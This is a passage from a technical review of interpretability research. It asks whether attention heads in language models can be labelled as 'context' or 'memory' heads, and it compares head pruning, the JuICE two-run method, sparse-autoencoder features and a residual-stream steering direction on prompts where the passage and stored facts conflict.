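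Even when researchers hold the other heads fixed, a path-patching score may include some self-repair. Unless they also fix the feed-forward blocks and the normalisation, neurons that normally erase part of the removed head's output can stop doing so, and the normalisation can rescale what remains.

A head can also have a low path patching score but a large effect when pruned. This can happen with an early head that mainly supplies information to later ones, as head 9.3 in Gemma might. If path patching holds those later heads fixed, the early head's score may be close to zero. Pruning it would deprive all of them of that information, and the memory answer could become much less likely.

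Pruning many heads at once may limit compensation, because the group can include both a main head and its backups. Jin and colleagues' pruning changed most answers, so compensation did not undo its effect. But they scored each head with all the others in place, which makes it hard to find a backup that has little influence in the intact model. Rescoring the remaining heads after each removal, as Gong and colleagues do, could reveal such backups.

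### Self-repair in knowledge conflicts

None of these self-repair studies tested context or memory heads on prompts where the context answer and the memory answer compete. Ahmad and colleagues came closest, because their false statements contradicted facts the model had learned, but the task was to judge each statement rather than choose between two answers. When Lin and colleagues disabled some retrieval heads, other retrieval heads became active, but their task involved no competing memory.

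Self-repair probably occurs on conflict prompts. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 is the strongest counterweight on the name task and also ranks among the heads that most favour the true answer on conflict prompts. Deleting a head that copies "Google" should weaken the suppression of "Google" and so restore part of the lost logit. Pruning a context head would then also change the output of a supposed memory head.

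Compensation may be harder to interpret when the prompt and memory agree. If the prompt correctly says that the capital of France is Paris, the model can copy "Paris" or recall it. Removing a copying head might then leave the answer unchanged because another head copies it or because the model recalls it. A conflict prompt, such as one that says the capital is Rome, separates these possibilities because copying produces "Rome" and recall produces "Paris".

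Researchers could measure this with existing methods. For each labelled head, they would record its direct effect on both answers, replace its output with one from a matched prompt, let the rest of the network run freely, and calculate self-repair separately for Rome and Paris. Separate calculations are needed because different effects can change the gap between the answers by the same amount. Suppose a context head adds 2.0 to Rome, but removing it shrinks Rome's lead by only 0.5. Later components may have restored 1.5 to Rome. Alternatively, Rome may have lost the full 2.0 while Paris lost 1.5, in which case nothing replaced the context head and removing it also damaged recall.

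## How reliable are interventions built on head labels?

An engineer who wants a model to resist false passages may not need to know what a head does, as long as reducing its output has the right effect. Changing one head is rarely enough, so most methods change several together, but heads that help when changed alone can then interfere with one another.

### Removing several heads together

Li and colleagues tested this in Gemma on coherent conflicts about capitals. They used a small part of their data to rank heads by how much zeroing each one raised the probability of the memory answer. They then zeroed the top-ranked heads together on the remaining questions.

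| Heads zeroed | Probability of the memory answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Top 1 | 0.12 |
| Top 3 | 0.24 |
| Top 10 | 0.14 |

Zeroing the first head raised the probability by 0.09. Two more heads of the same strength would have brought the total to 0.30, so 0.24 is about what one would expect if the other two were slightly weaker and the effects added up. But zeroing the next seven heads as well lowered the probability by 0.10, although zeroing each one alone had raised it.

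Li and colleagues' explanation is that a head's output depends on what it receives from earlier layers, so once earlier heads are removed, a later head may stop doing what it did when the researchers scored it. Alternatively, backup heads could become active, or zeroing so many heads could damage the model's ability to give any sensible answer. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the researchers measured only the memory answer. If the lost 0.10 went to unrelated words instead of the false capital, the model was probably malfunctioning.

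### Running the model twice

Li and colleagues designed a method called JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice", to deal with this interference and with heads that reverse between types of conflict. It can favour either the memory answer or the context answer, and it has four steps:

1. **Score the heads.** Take four example facts and write each as a prompt with no conflict, a substitution conflict and a coherent conflict. Scale one head's output up or down by several factors and record the change in the probability of the desired answer. Repeat this for every head.
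2. **Filter them.** Discard any head whose total effect is harmful on even one of the three kinds of prompt. Make one list of heads that help when amplified and another of heads that help when weakened or reversed. Keep the top five on each list for a small model, or the top ten for a larger one.
3. **Run the model once.** Give it the user's prompt, change nothing, and store the outputs of the selected heads.
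4. **Run it again.** Give it the same prompt, and add a scaled copy of each stored output to whatever the head produces this time.

The output that the rest of the network receives from a selected head is therefore

$$h_{\text{used}} = h_{\text{second run}} + \beta\, h_{\text{first run}}$$

The researchers choose $\beta$ on a validation set, from 0 to 5 for the heads they amplify and from 0 to −3 for the others.

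When $\beta$ is −1, JuICE has the same effect as pruning a head if the head receives the same input in both runs, because its two outputs cancel. But suppose the head adds 2.0 to Rome in the first run and, because other heads have changed, adds 1.5 to Paris in the second. Pruning would delete the useful 1.5, while JuICE keeps it and also subtracts 2.0 from Rome.

The same arithmetic can make JuICE less effective than pruning when a selected head is a backup. Suppose such a head adds 0.1 to Rome in the first run but 1.2 in the second, because JuICE has removed the main copying head. Subtracting the stored output leaves 1.1 of the head's contribution to Rome, whereas pruning the head would remove all of it.

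### Why pruning both heads can fail

Li and colleagues use their two-layer toy model to argue for the two-run design. The model's first head marks the token after an earlier "is". Its second head can either copy that token, "Rome", or recall "Paris". When copying dominates, removing either head makes "Rome" less likely, so an ablation study would label both as context heads.

However, removing the first head erases the mark. The second head then attends most to "France" and switches from copying to recall. Pruning the second head too, because of its old label, removes the only component that could supply "Paris".

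We can quantify this with the toy model formulas given earlier. The table uses invented strengths ($C_1 = 3$, $C_2 = C_3 = 1$, $C_4 = 3$) and a sequence of 12 tokens.

| Intervention | Push on Rome | Push on Paris |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Remove the first head | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| Remove both heads | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract both stored outputs (JuICE, $\beta = -1$) | −0.54 | 0.35 |

Removing only the first head would have been enough, so rescoring the second head after that removal would also have avoided the mistake. The toy model is also unusually fragile because no other component can recall Paris, whereas a real model has other heads and feed-forward blocks that may still supply the answer.

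Li and colleagues direct the argument partly at PH3, the pruning method of Jin and colleagues, but it fits PH3 poorly. Path patching would hold the second head fixed while testing the first, so the first would score close to zero and PH3 would not select it for pruning. The argument applies better to methods that choose heads by ablation.

### JuICE compared with pruning

Li and colleagues compared the two methods on six base models. They chose heads using data on world capitals, then tested the methods on questions about capitals and five other topics. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers from memory. The "one run" version selects heads the same way as JuICE but scales their outputs directly during a single run.

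| Model | Method | No conflict | Substitution | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| | Pruning (PH3) | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| | JuICE, one run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| | JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| | Pruning (PH3) | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| | JuICE, one run | 80.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| | JuICE | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

In Gemma, pruning helped on conflict prompts but lowered performance by 17 points when there was no conflict, while JuICE did not lower it. In Llama 2, pruning was about as good as JuICE on substitution conflicts and worse only on coherent ones. In Olmo, pruning scored slightly higher than JuICE on substitution conflicts, at 78.4% compared with 77.5%.

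Most of JuICE's advantage over pruning on coherent conflicts comes from topics other than capitals. In Gemma, pruning scored 88.1% on capitals and JuICE scored 93.0%, but on athletes' sports pruning scored 33.3% and JuICE scored 91.9%. Discarding inconsistent heads may therefore help the selected heads transfer to other topics, as Li and colleagues intended. The second run also helped, adding 21 points to Gemma's coherent score and 12 to Llama 2's.

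JuICE also increased reliance on the prompt. Li and colleagues tested it on five datasets in which the right answer follows the prompt rather than the model's memory. In one, the prompt instructs the model to end a well-known proverb with the wrong word. Gemma's average accuracy was 45.0% without intervention, 60.0% with pruning and 66.2% with JuICE. However, the researchers had chosen the heads using the proverb dataset. Excluding that dataset, the averages are 49.6%, 60.6% and 64.1%, and JuICE's lead over pruning falls from 6.2 points to 3.5.

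Li and colleagues, who designed JuICE, ran this comparison, and their setup may have put pruning at a disadvantage. Jin and colleagues tuned the percentage of heads to prune, and 5% usually worked well. Li and colleagues describe choosing among 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 15 pruned heads. If that description is literal, they never pruned more than 15 of Llama 2's 1,024 heads, while 5% would be about 51. However, pruning had 200 examples for choosing heads, and JuICE had only four. When pruning had the same four examples, Gemma's accuracy on coherent conflicts was 0.1%.

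JuICE still improved accuracy when the prompts were reworded, but by less. With randomly chosen phrasings, its accuracy on coherent conflicts in Llama 3 8B fell from 84.7% to 70.7%, compared with 1.6% for the unmodified model.

### Tests by other researchers

In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested pruning and JuICE on four newer instruction-tuned models. They were promoting their own method, so they had no obvious reason to favour either of these two over the other. The table shows the percentage of outputs that gave only the desired answer on NQ-Swap's altered passages.

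| Model | Desired answer | No intervention | Pruning (PH3) | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Memory | 33.7 | 48.3 | 53.4 |
| | Context | 49.4 | 52.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Memory | 46.5 | 47.8 | 53.3 |
| | Context | 36.7 | 51.5 | 48.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Memory | 32.8 | 61.5 | 78.4 |
| | Context | 52.6 | 54.3 | 66.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Memory | 42.2 | 49.5 | 57.1 |
| | Context | 45.8 | 49.1 | 58.3 |

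JuICE did better in seven of these eight comparisons and in all eight on a second dataset, MacNoise. However, the table credits PH3 to Li and colleagues and JuICE to Jin and colleagues, which is the wrong way round. If only the citations are wrong, the result supports JuICE, but if the method names are wrong instead, it supports pruning. Both methods helped every time, though most gains were far smaller than those in the original papers. For example, pruning raised Qwen3-8B's memory answers by 1.3 points.

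JuICE mostly failed on more realistic tasks. Lou and colleagues used it to increase reliance on the prompt in seven benchmarks that test whether a model can use retrieved documents, remember a long conversation or follow detailed instructions. Across the four models, JuICE lowered 23 of the 28 scores, left two unchanged and raised three. Many of the losses were small, but a method that makes models follow their prompts should have raised scores. In these tasks, the model often has no remembered answer that conflicts with the prompt, so heads chosen to settle such conflicts may not help much.

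*Where Knowledge Collides* applied JuICE's two runs to conflicts within a model's memory. The researchers trained four models on biographies of invented people, some of whom appeared with two different universities. For each question, they found the 30 heads that most strongly promoted each university. They either zeroed the heads promoting the model's answer or used JuICE to amplify those promoting the other university. JuICE changed the answer in 84% to 99% of cases, while zeroing changed it in 43% to 65%. On real facts, JuICE succeeded in only 48% to 78% of cases.

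Many of the top heads supported both universities. Excluding these shared heads left an average of only 7 to 14, depending on the model. Zeroing just the remaining heads raised the success rate in OPT-2.7B from 48% to 99%, presumably because it no longer removed support for the answer the researchers wanted. The shared heads resemble the invented head B, which raised both Rome and Paris. They aren't evidence that heads combine context with memory, since both universities came from training. On real facts, excluding the shared heads made zeroing slightly to much less effective in all four models, so heads with an exclusive label were not always better ones to remove.

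Some interventions also do harm when no conflict exists, as pruning did in Gemma. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) describes a way to limit this in models that process both text and images. A classifier uses the activity of heads that resist false answers to detect when the text and image conflict. The method ablates the heads that promote false answers only when the classifier detects a conflict. The classifier's AUC was 0.89 to 0.95 on conflicts about objects. The same approach could work for factual conflicts in text if a classifier could detect them as reliably.

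### Control without a correct label

Intervention experiments are usually scored by which answer gets the higher logit, and changing a head can alter that result even when the head's label is wrong. Suppose Rome, the answer given in the context, leads Paris, the memorized answer, by 0.5 logits, and a head adds 0.60 to Rome and 0.75 to Paris. Adding five extra copies of the head's output raises Rome by 3.0 and Paris by 3.75, so Paris now leads by 0.25. The head then looks like a memory head, although it supports both answers almost equally.

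JuICE's high success rate in *Where Knowledge Collides* has a similar weakness. For each question, the researchers chose heads that already pushed the desired answer, then amplified them fivefold. This could succeed with almost any head that happened to favour the answer to that question, whatever it did on others.

Lou and colleagues' method gives good control over whether a model answers from memory or from context, without labelling any heads. They take the model's average residual stream on questions alone and subtract its average on the same questions with a conflicting passage. Adding a multiple of this difference at one layer favours memory, and subtracting it favours context. The method did better than JuICE in 13 of the 16 comparisons on NQ-Swap and MacNoise.

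The same caution applies to context-memory superposition, the claim by Li and colleagues that heads have mixed roles. Mixed roles may explain why JuICE works well, but JuICE also amplifies some heads while weakening others, tunes the strength of both changes, and screens heads on three kinds of prompt. Any of these could make it better than pruning even if most heads had a single role.

A failed intervention doesn't disprove a label either, since later components may have compensated.

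### Pruning and verbatim memorisation

A study of a different kind of memory, word-for-word recall of training passages, shows how easily an effect of pruning could lead to a false label. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) gave a model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly.

The researchers looked for heads that a model could lose without becoming worse at predicting text, not for memory heads. They trained an on-off switch for each head, once with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and once with LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. The two searches produced different sets of heads. For comparison, they also removed equal numbers of random heads. The table gives the results for Pythia-2.8B, which has 1,024 heads.

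| Heads removed | Number | Passages still reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20,000 |
| Chosen with WikiText | 396 | 2,875 |
| Random | 396 | 4,326 |
| Chosen with LAMBADA | 249 | 6,995 |
| Random | 249 | 7,326 |

Removing either selected set of heads greatly reduced memorisation, and removing the larger set reduced it more. Removing random heads had nearly the same effect. This shows that losing a large number of heads is enough to disrupt memorisation, so someone who tested only the 396 heads chosen with WikiText might have called them memory heads without enough evidence.

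Removing random heads did far more damage to the model's general ability. It cut LAMBADA accuracy from 75% to 36%, while removing the heads chosen with LAMBADA left it at 75%. The choice of heads therefore mattered for preserving general ability, but much less for suppressing memorised text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that verbatim memorisation is spread across many heads. The two selected sets may still have had many heads in common, so the results don't rule out a smaller group of heads that matters more than the rest.

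These tests don't measure factual recall. Reproducing a passage requires 32 correct tokens in a row, so a small drop in accuracy per token causes a large drop in passages reproduced. A model that got each token right 94% of the time, independently of the others, would reproduce only about 14% of the passages, the same share that remained after pruning the larger selected set. Recalling that Paris is the capital of France takes only one correct answer, so it could easily survive the same pruning. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did not test this, and they list factual recall among the abilities that their two benchmarks may not reflect.

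### Checking a label before using it

Random heads are a useful control, but having a larger effect than they do is not enough. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) tested GPT-2 small on repeating a sequence of four words. The five heads that mattered most on half of the examples also mattered on the other half. Zeroing one of them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers.

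The five heads labelled as copying heads clearly matter to the model's performance, but the results don't show that they matter specifically for copying. Ablating them hurt arithmetic as well as copying, and the difference between the two effects was not reliably larger than for random heads. A larger repeat of the experiment further weakened the evidence for a specific role in copying.

Huang also found a simple programming error that can ruin such a study. Some code zeroes part of a layer's attention output after the model has mixed the heads together, which removes part of every head's output instead of all of one head's. The resulting scores were almost unrelated to the correct ones, and the two top-five lists shared no heads.

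These results, together with those on conflict prompts, suggest four checks before anyone prunes or rescales a head because of its label:

1. **Measure both answers.** Record how the intervention changes the logits of Rome and Paris separately, along with the share of answers that name neither city. Accuracy alone can hide damage. Gemma gave the memory answer on only 0.2% of coherent conflicts, so a change that made recall even worse would barely register.
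2. **Use several kinds of prompt.** Include substitution conflicts, coherent conflicts, reworded questions and topics that played no part in choosing the heads. Prompts with no conflict belong in the test as well, because a deployed model will see many of them.
3. **Remove heads together as well as singly.** Compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects, and rescore the remaining heads after each removal.
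4. **Compare with random heads.** Draw many random sets of the same size from the same layers, and change them by the same amount. Li and colleagues compared JuICE with instructions, pruning and other methods, but not with equally strong scaling of random heads. An unrelated task, such as arithmetic, can then show whether the labelled heads affect the choice between sources or the model's performance in general.

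## Would units smaller than heads give cleaner labels?

Head 9.3 in Gemma favours the memory answer after one false sentence and the context answer after a longer passage. The head may contain two mechanisms, each of which would keep the same label in both cases if researchers could separate them. If so, it could still be right to label components as context or memory, but the labels would have to apply to the mechanisms rather than the whole head.

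A head can contain several mechanisms because its output can point in many directions. A feed-forward neuron always writes the same vector and varies only the amount, whereas a head in GPT-2 small can write any combination of up to 64 independent vectors. It could write a copied city along one vector and a recalled city along another. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) points out that later components could then tell the two outputs apart without information from any other head.

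Luger and colleagues found a clear case of a head with three jobs in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. Earlier research had described it as tracking the width of a line of text, which it does by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three jobs. The researchers are fairly confident that the jobs are unrelated, but they have not yet split the head into three and shown that the parts together reproduce the original head.

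Some heads seem to have only one job. One head was known for picking answers to multiple-choice questions. On other text, it copies whatever content the model has marked as relevant, which is probably a more general form of the same job. McDougall and colleagues report that head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, the copy suppressor, also has one main role across the model's training data.

### Splitting attention outputs into features

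To estimate how common multiple jobs are, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features. The researchers trained one for each layer, on the outputs of all 12 heads joined end to end, before the output matrix $W_O$ acts on them:

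$$z = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $z$ is the joined output, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is its strength (zero or positive), $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Typically 3 to 21 features are active at once, depending on the layer. Each head has its own 64 numbers in $d_i$, and their overall magnitude shows how much the head contributes to the feature.

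For each head, the researchers took the ten features that depended on it most and read examples of text that activated them. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two jobs. This estimate is rough because it relies on human judgement, and a reader can miss what ten features have in common. The autoencoders are also imperfect. Replacing a layer's output with their reconstruction preserved between 76% and 99% of what the layer contributes to the model's predictions.

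Kissane and colleagues checked one head without using an autoencoder. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits (as in "Image 2/8" followed by "Image 5/8") and completes web links. They ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time on each task, and removing head 10.2 reduced performance the most on both. The digit comes from the prompt, while the model learned the usual form of a link in training, so this head comes fairly close to using both context and memory. But knowing what links look like is not the same as recalling a fact, and neither task puts context and memory in conflict. The 90% figure also includes heads that do several jobs that could all get the same label, such as two kinds of copying.

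### What a feature's label would describe

Features do remove one source of inconsistency. The direct effect of a feature on the score of word $w$ is

$$\text{push on } w = f_i\,(d_i W_O)\cdot u_w$$

Since $f_i$ is never negative and everything else is fixed, a feature that directly raises "Rome" does so whenever it is active, whereas a head can raise "Rome" on one prompt and lower it on another.

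However, a word can come from either source. "Rome" is the context answer if the prompt says Rome is the capital of France, but it is the memory answer if the prompt says Madrid is the capital of Italy. A feature that raised "Rome" on both prompts would get a different label on each, even though it did the same thing both times. The label would have to depend on what activates the feature as well as what it writes.

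Some features activate under conditions that would justify a context label. In a small two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found one that makes "board" a more likely prediction when the current word appeared just before "board" earlier in the text, along with hundreds of similar features for other words. The drawback of this detail is that a single copying head could do what hundreds of features describe. Luger and colleagues make the same criticism of several methods that split attention into single output directions. For a head that copies whatever it reads, the label "copying head" may be more useful than a long list of words.

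Features can still reveal differences between heads that share a label. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 small both attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. Their features suggested that head 5.1 needs a match of at least two tokens. To test this, Kissane and colleagues altered real text so that only one token matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the token after the match fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. A head like 5.1 could therefore look like a context head on a conflict prompt that repeats "The capital of France is", but contribute little on one that ends with a reworded question, where there may be no long match.

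### Jobs spread over several heads

Splitting heads into smaller parts is not enough if several heads share a job. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied this in a toy transformer with two layers of eight heads and no feed-forward blocks. Each sequence contained two labelled handwritten characters, then a third for the network to label. During training, the third character always matched one of the first two, and each of the 12,800 character types kept its own label throughout. The network could therefore either copy the matching character's label from the sequence or recall the label it had learned for that type.

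By the end of training, the network used both context and memory. Even when the correct label appeared beside a character of the wrong type, the network preferred it to the other label in the sequence 98.7% of the time. When the correct label was missing from the sequence, the network almost never produced it. The network thus copied a label from the context but used stored knowledge to select which one, so neither "context" nor "memory" alone fully describes the mechanism.

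The second-layer heads that did the copying looked alike on average, but their attention differed from one sequence to the next. Singh and colleagues made one head focus more strongly on the label it already attended to most. This improved performance when the other second-layer heads were switched off, but often made it worse when they were active, so the heads' effects did not simply add up. The researchers suspect that the eight heads jointly store the thousands of associations, though they call the evidence preliminary.

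Earlier in training, the same network had relied mainly on the pairings shown in the sequence. Singh and colleagues took saved versions of the network from that period and replaced their second layer with the one from the end of training. The networks' behaviour hardly changed, so the switch in strategy must have come mostly from the first layer. The second-layer heads did nearly the same computation under both strategies, so dividing them into smaller parts would not reveal which strategy the network was using.

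Evidence from real language models is less clear. Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they knew of no confirmed example of a feature spread over several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (October 2026) divides a model's weights into parts and reports that the parts in attention layers are interpretable and usually span several heads. It describes attention to the previous token, for example, in terms of such parts. This is a good reason not to assume that useful units fit inside heads, but Luger and colleagues were asking specifically for a behaviour that is hard to recognise in any single head.

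### A direction that selects the source

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case for a smaller unit in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. They looked for a single direction in the residual stream that determines whether a model answers from the context or from memory. Each prompt contained a false claim, a question and an instruction either to ignore the context or to listen only to it. The model got credit only if it answered correctly under both instructions, so a model that always followed the context would score zero.

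They fine-tuned the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B on this task, then searched for the direction in three steps:

1. **Find the layers.** They ran two prompts that differed only in the instruction, and moved the attention outputs at the last token from one run to the other. Moving the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer.
2. **Learn the direction.** They took the residual stream after layer 16 and replaced only its component along a direction $u$ with the value from the other run. They adjusted $u$ until this replacement made the model give the answer that the other instruction called for.
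3. **Set the value by hand.** They deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the component to +6 for a context answer or −6 for a memory answer.

With $u$ scaled to length one and $c$ as the chosen value, the last step changes the residual stream vector $h$ to

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (u\cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

Changing only the component along $u$ gave 83% accuracy on the pairs, compared with 95% when the fine-tuned model received the instruction in words. Single heads had given much less control over memory answers in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

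The same direction worked in some other versions of the model. In the instruct model without fine-tuning, it gave 73%, well above what the written instruction achieved. In the base model, it gave 0% without examples, but with ten examples in the prompt it did better than in the fine-tuned instruct model. It had little effect on a fine-tuned base model, perhaps because that model's weights differed most from those of the model where the researchers found the direction. They repeated the search in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B and found a direction in each that also transferred to related versions.

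This direction seems to carry the choice between the two answers, which later layers use to retrieve "Rome" or "Paris", rather than either answer itself. Minder and colleagues could not effectively transfer either answer between prompts without including the attention output of layer 24, so layer 24 may retrieve the context answer or the memory answer depending on the choice. This fits Li and colleagues' view that a component's role depends on its input, but different heads among the layer's 32 could handle the two answers.

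The direction is also not strictly part of a head, because any head or feed-forward block in the earlier layers can write along it. Labelling the direction therefore does not identify which heads set its value. Most of the evidence that models use it comes from prompts with explicit instructions. Across versions of the model, accuracy correlated at 0.908 with how far apart the two instructions moved the value along the direction. When the prompt had no instruction, setting the value by hand changed the answer, but this doesn't establish that the model normally chooses between sources this way.

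### Does the model use the direction?

A direction that researchers find by optimisation can steer a model even if the model does not normally use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that returns its input unchanged. For an input $x$, the three hidden units are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero.

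Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher wants the network to behave as if it were 5. Replacing the third unit's value does this, but so does replacing the component along a direction that combines the first two units equally. The second intervention uses the variation in the first unit to activate the second unit, changing the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is then $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, although the third unit, which normally carries the signal, still has its original value.

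Makelov and colleagues found something similar when GPT-2 small had to choose between two names. They optimised one direction inside a feed-forward block and another in the residual stream, so that replacing the component along either direction would make the model choose the wrong name. They then removed the part of each direction they considered disconnected from the output and repeated the test. A reduction of more than 100% in the correct name's lead means that the model favours the wrong name on average.

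| What the researchers replaced | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All activations in the feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole feed-forward block slightly increased the right name's lead, but replacing one direction inside the block removed nearly half of it. Most of this effect disappeared when the direction's disconnected part was removed. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same removal, and Makelov and colleagues conclude that residual stream directions are less likely to be misleading.

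Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that do not affect the output, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part. They apply the test to the toy network's third unit, which does carry the signal. After they remove its disconnected part, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test appears to reject the right answer.

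That result depends on not rescaling the direction after removing the disconnected part, which shortens it. Makelov and colleagues do rescale what remains to length one, as Wu, Geiger and colleagues acknowledge. With that rescaling, the output reaches 5 for both the third unit and the misleading direction, because a network with one output has only one direction that affects that output. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test separates faithful directions from misleading ones.

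The reply also objects that finding a direction that switches only 4.2% of answers is a failure to find anything, not a false discovery. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in the lead because several components usually share a signal, so one that removes half of the lead matters even if it rarely switches the answer alone. Whichever measure is used, the reply doesn't show that a direction that steers the model must be one the model normally uses.

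The direction Minder and colleagues found has stronger support than the one in the feed-forward block. It is in the residual stream, and replacing the full attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 also switched the answer, so those layers carry relevant information. Its value also changes with the instruction in models that follow instructions well. A useful further test would be to leave the instruction in the prompt and hold the direction at a neutral value. If the model still followed the instruction, it would also have to be using another route.

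### Splitting heads on conflict prompts

Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to steer models when context and memory conflict. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes one such method, SpARE, which finds features associated with using the context or memory and changes them to favour either source. SpARE works on a model's hidden states, which combine the outputs of many components, so its features do not divide a particular head into context and memory parts.

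Other methods split attention into smaller parts, but on different tasks. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) splits the calculation of where a head attends into separate directions. In Pythia heads involved in choosing between two names, the number of directions needed to account for a head's attention generally fell during training. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces an attention layer's heads with a larger set of simpler units, each writing in a single direction.

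Head 9.3 in Gemma would be a good case for testing these methods on a conflict between context and memory. Researchers could split its output into features on two prompts, a single false sentence and a longer passage, then measure each feature's effect on the context answer and the memory answer. If one group of features favoured memory on the first prompt and a different group favoured context on the second, smaller units would give more stable labels. If the same features were active at similar strengths on both prompts, the reversal would have to come from later components, and splitting the head would not remove it.
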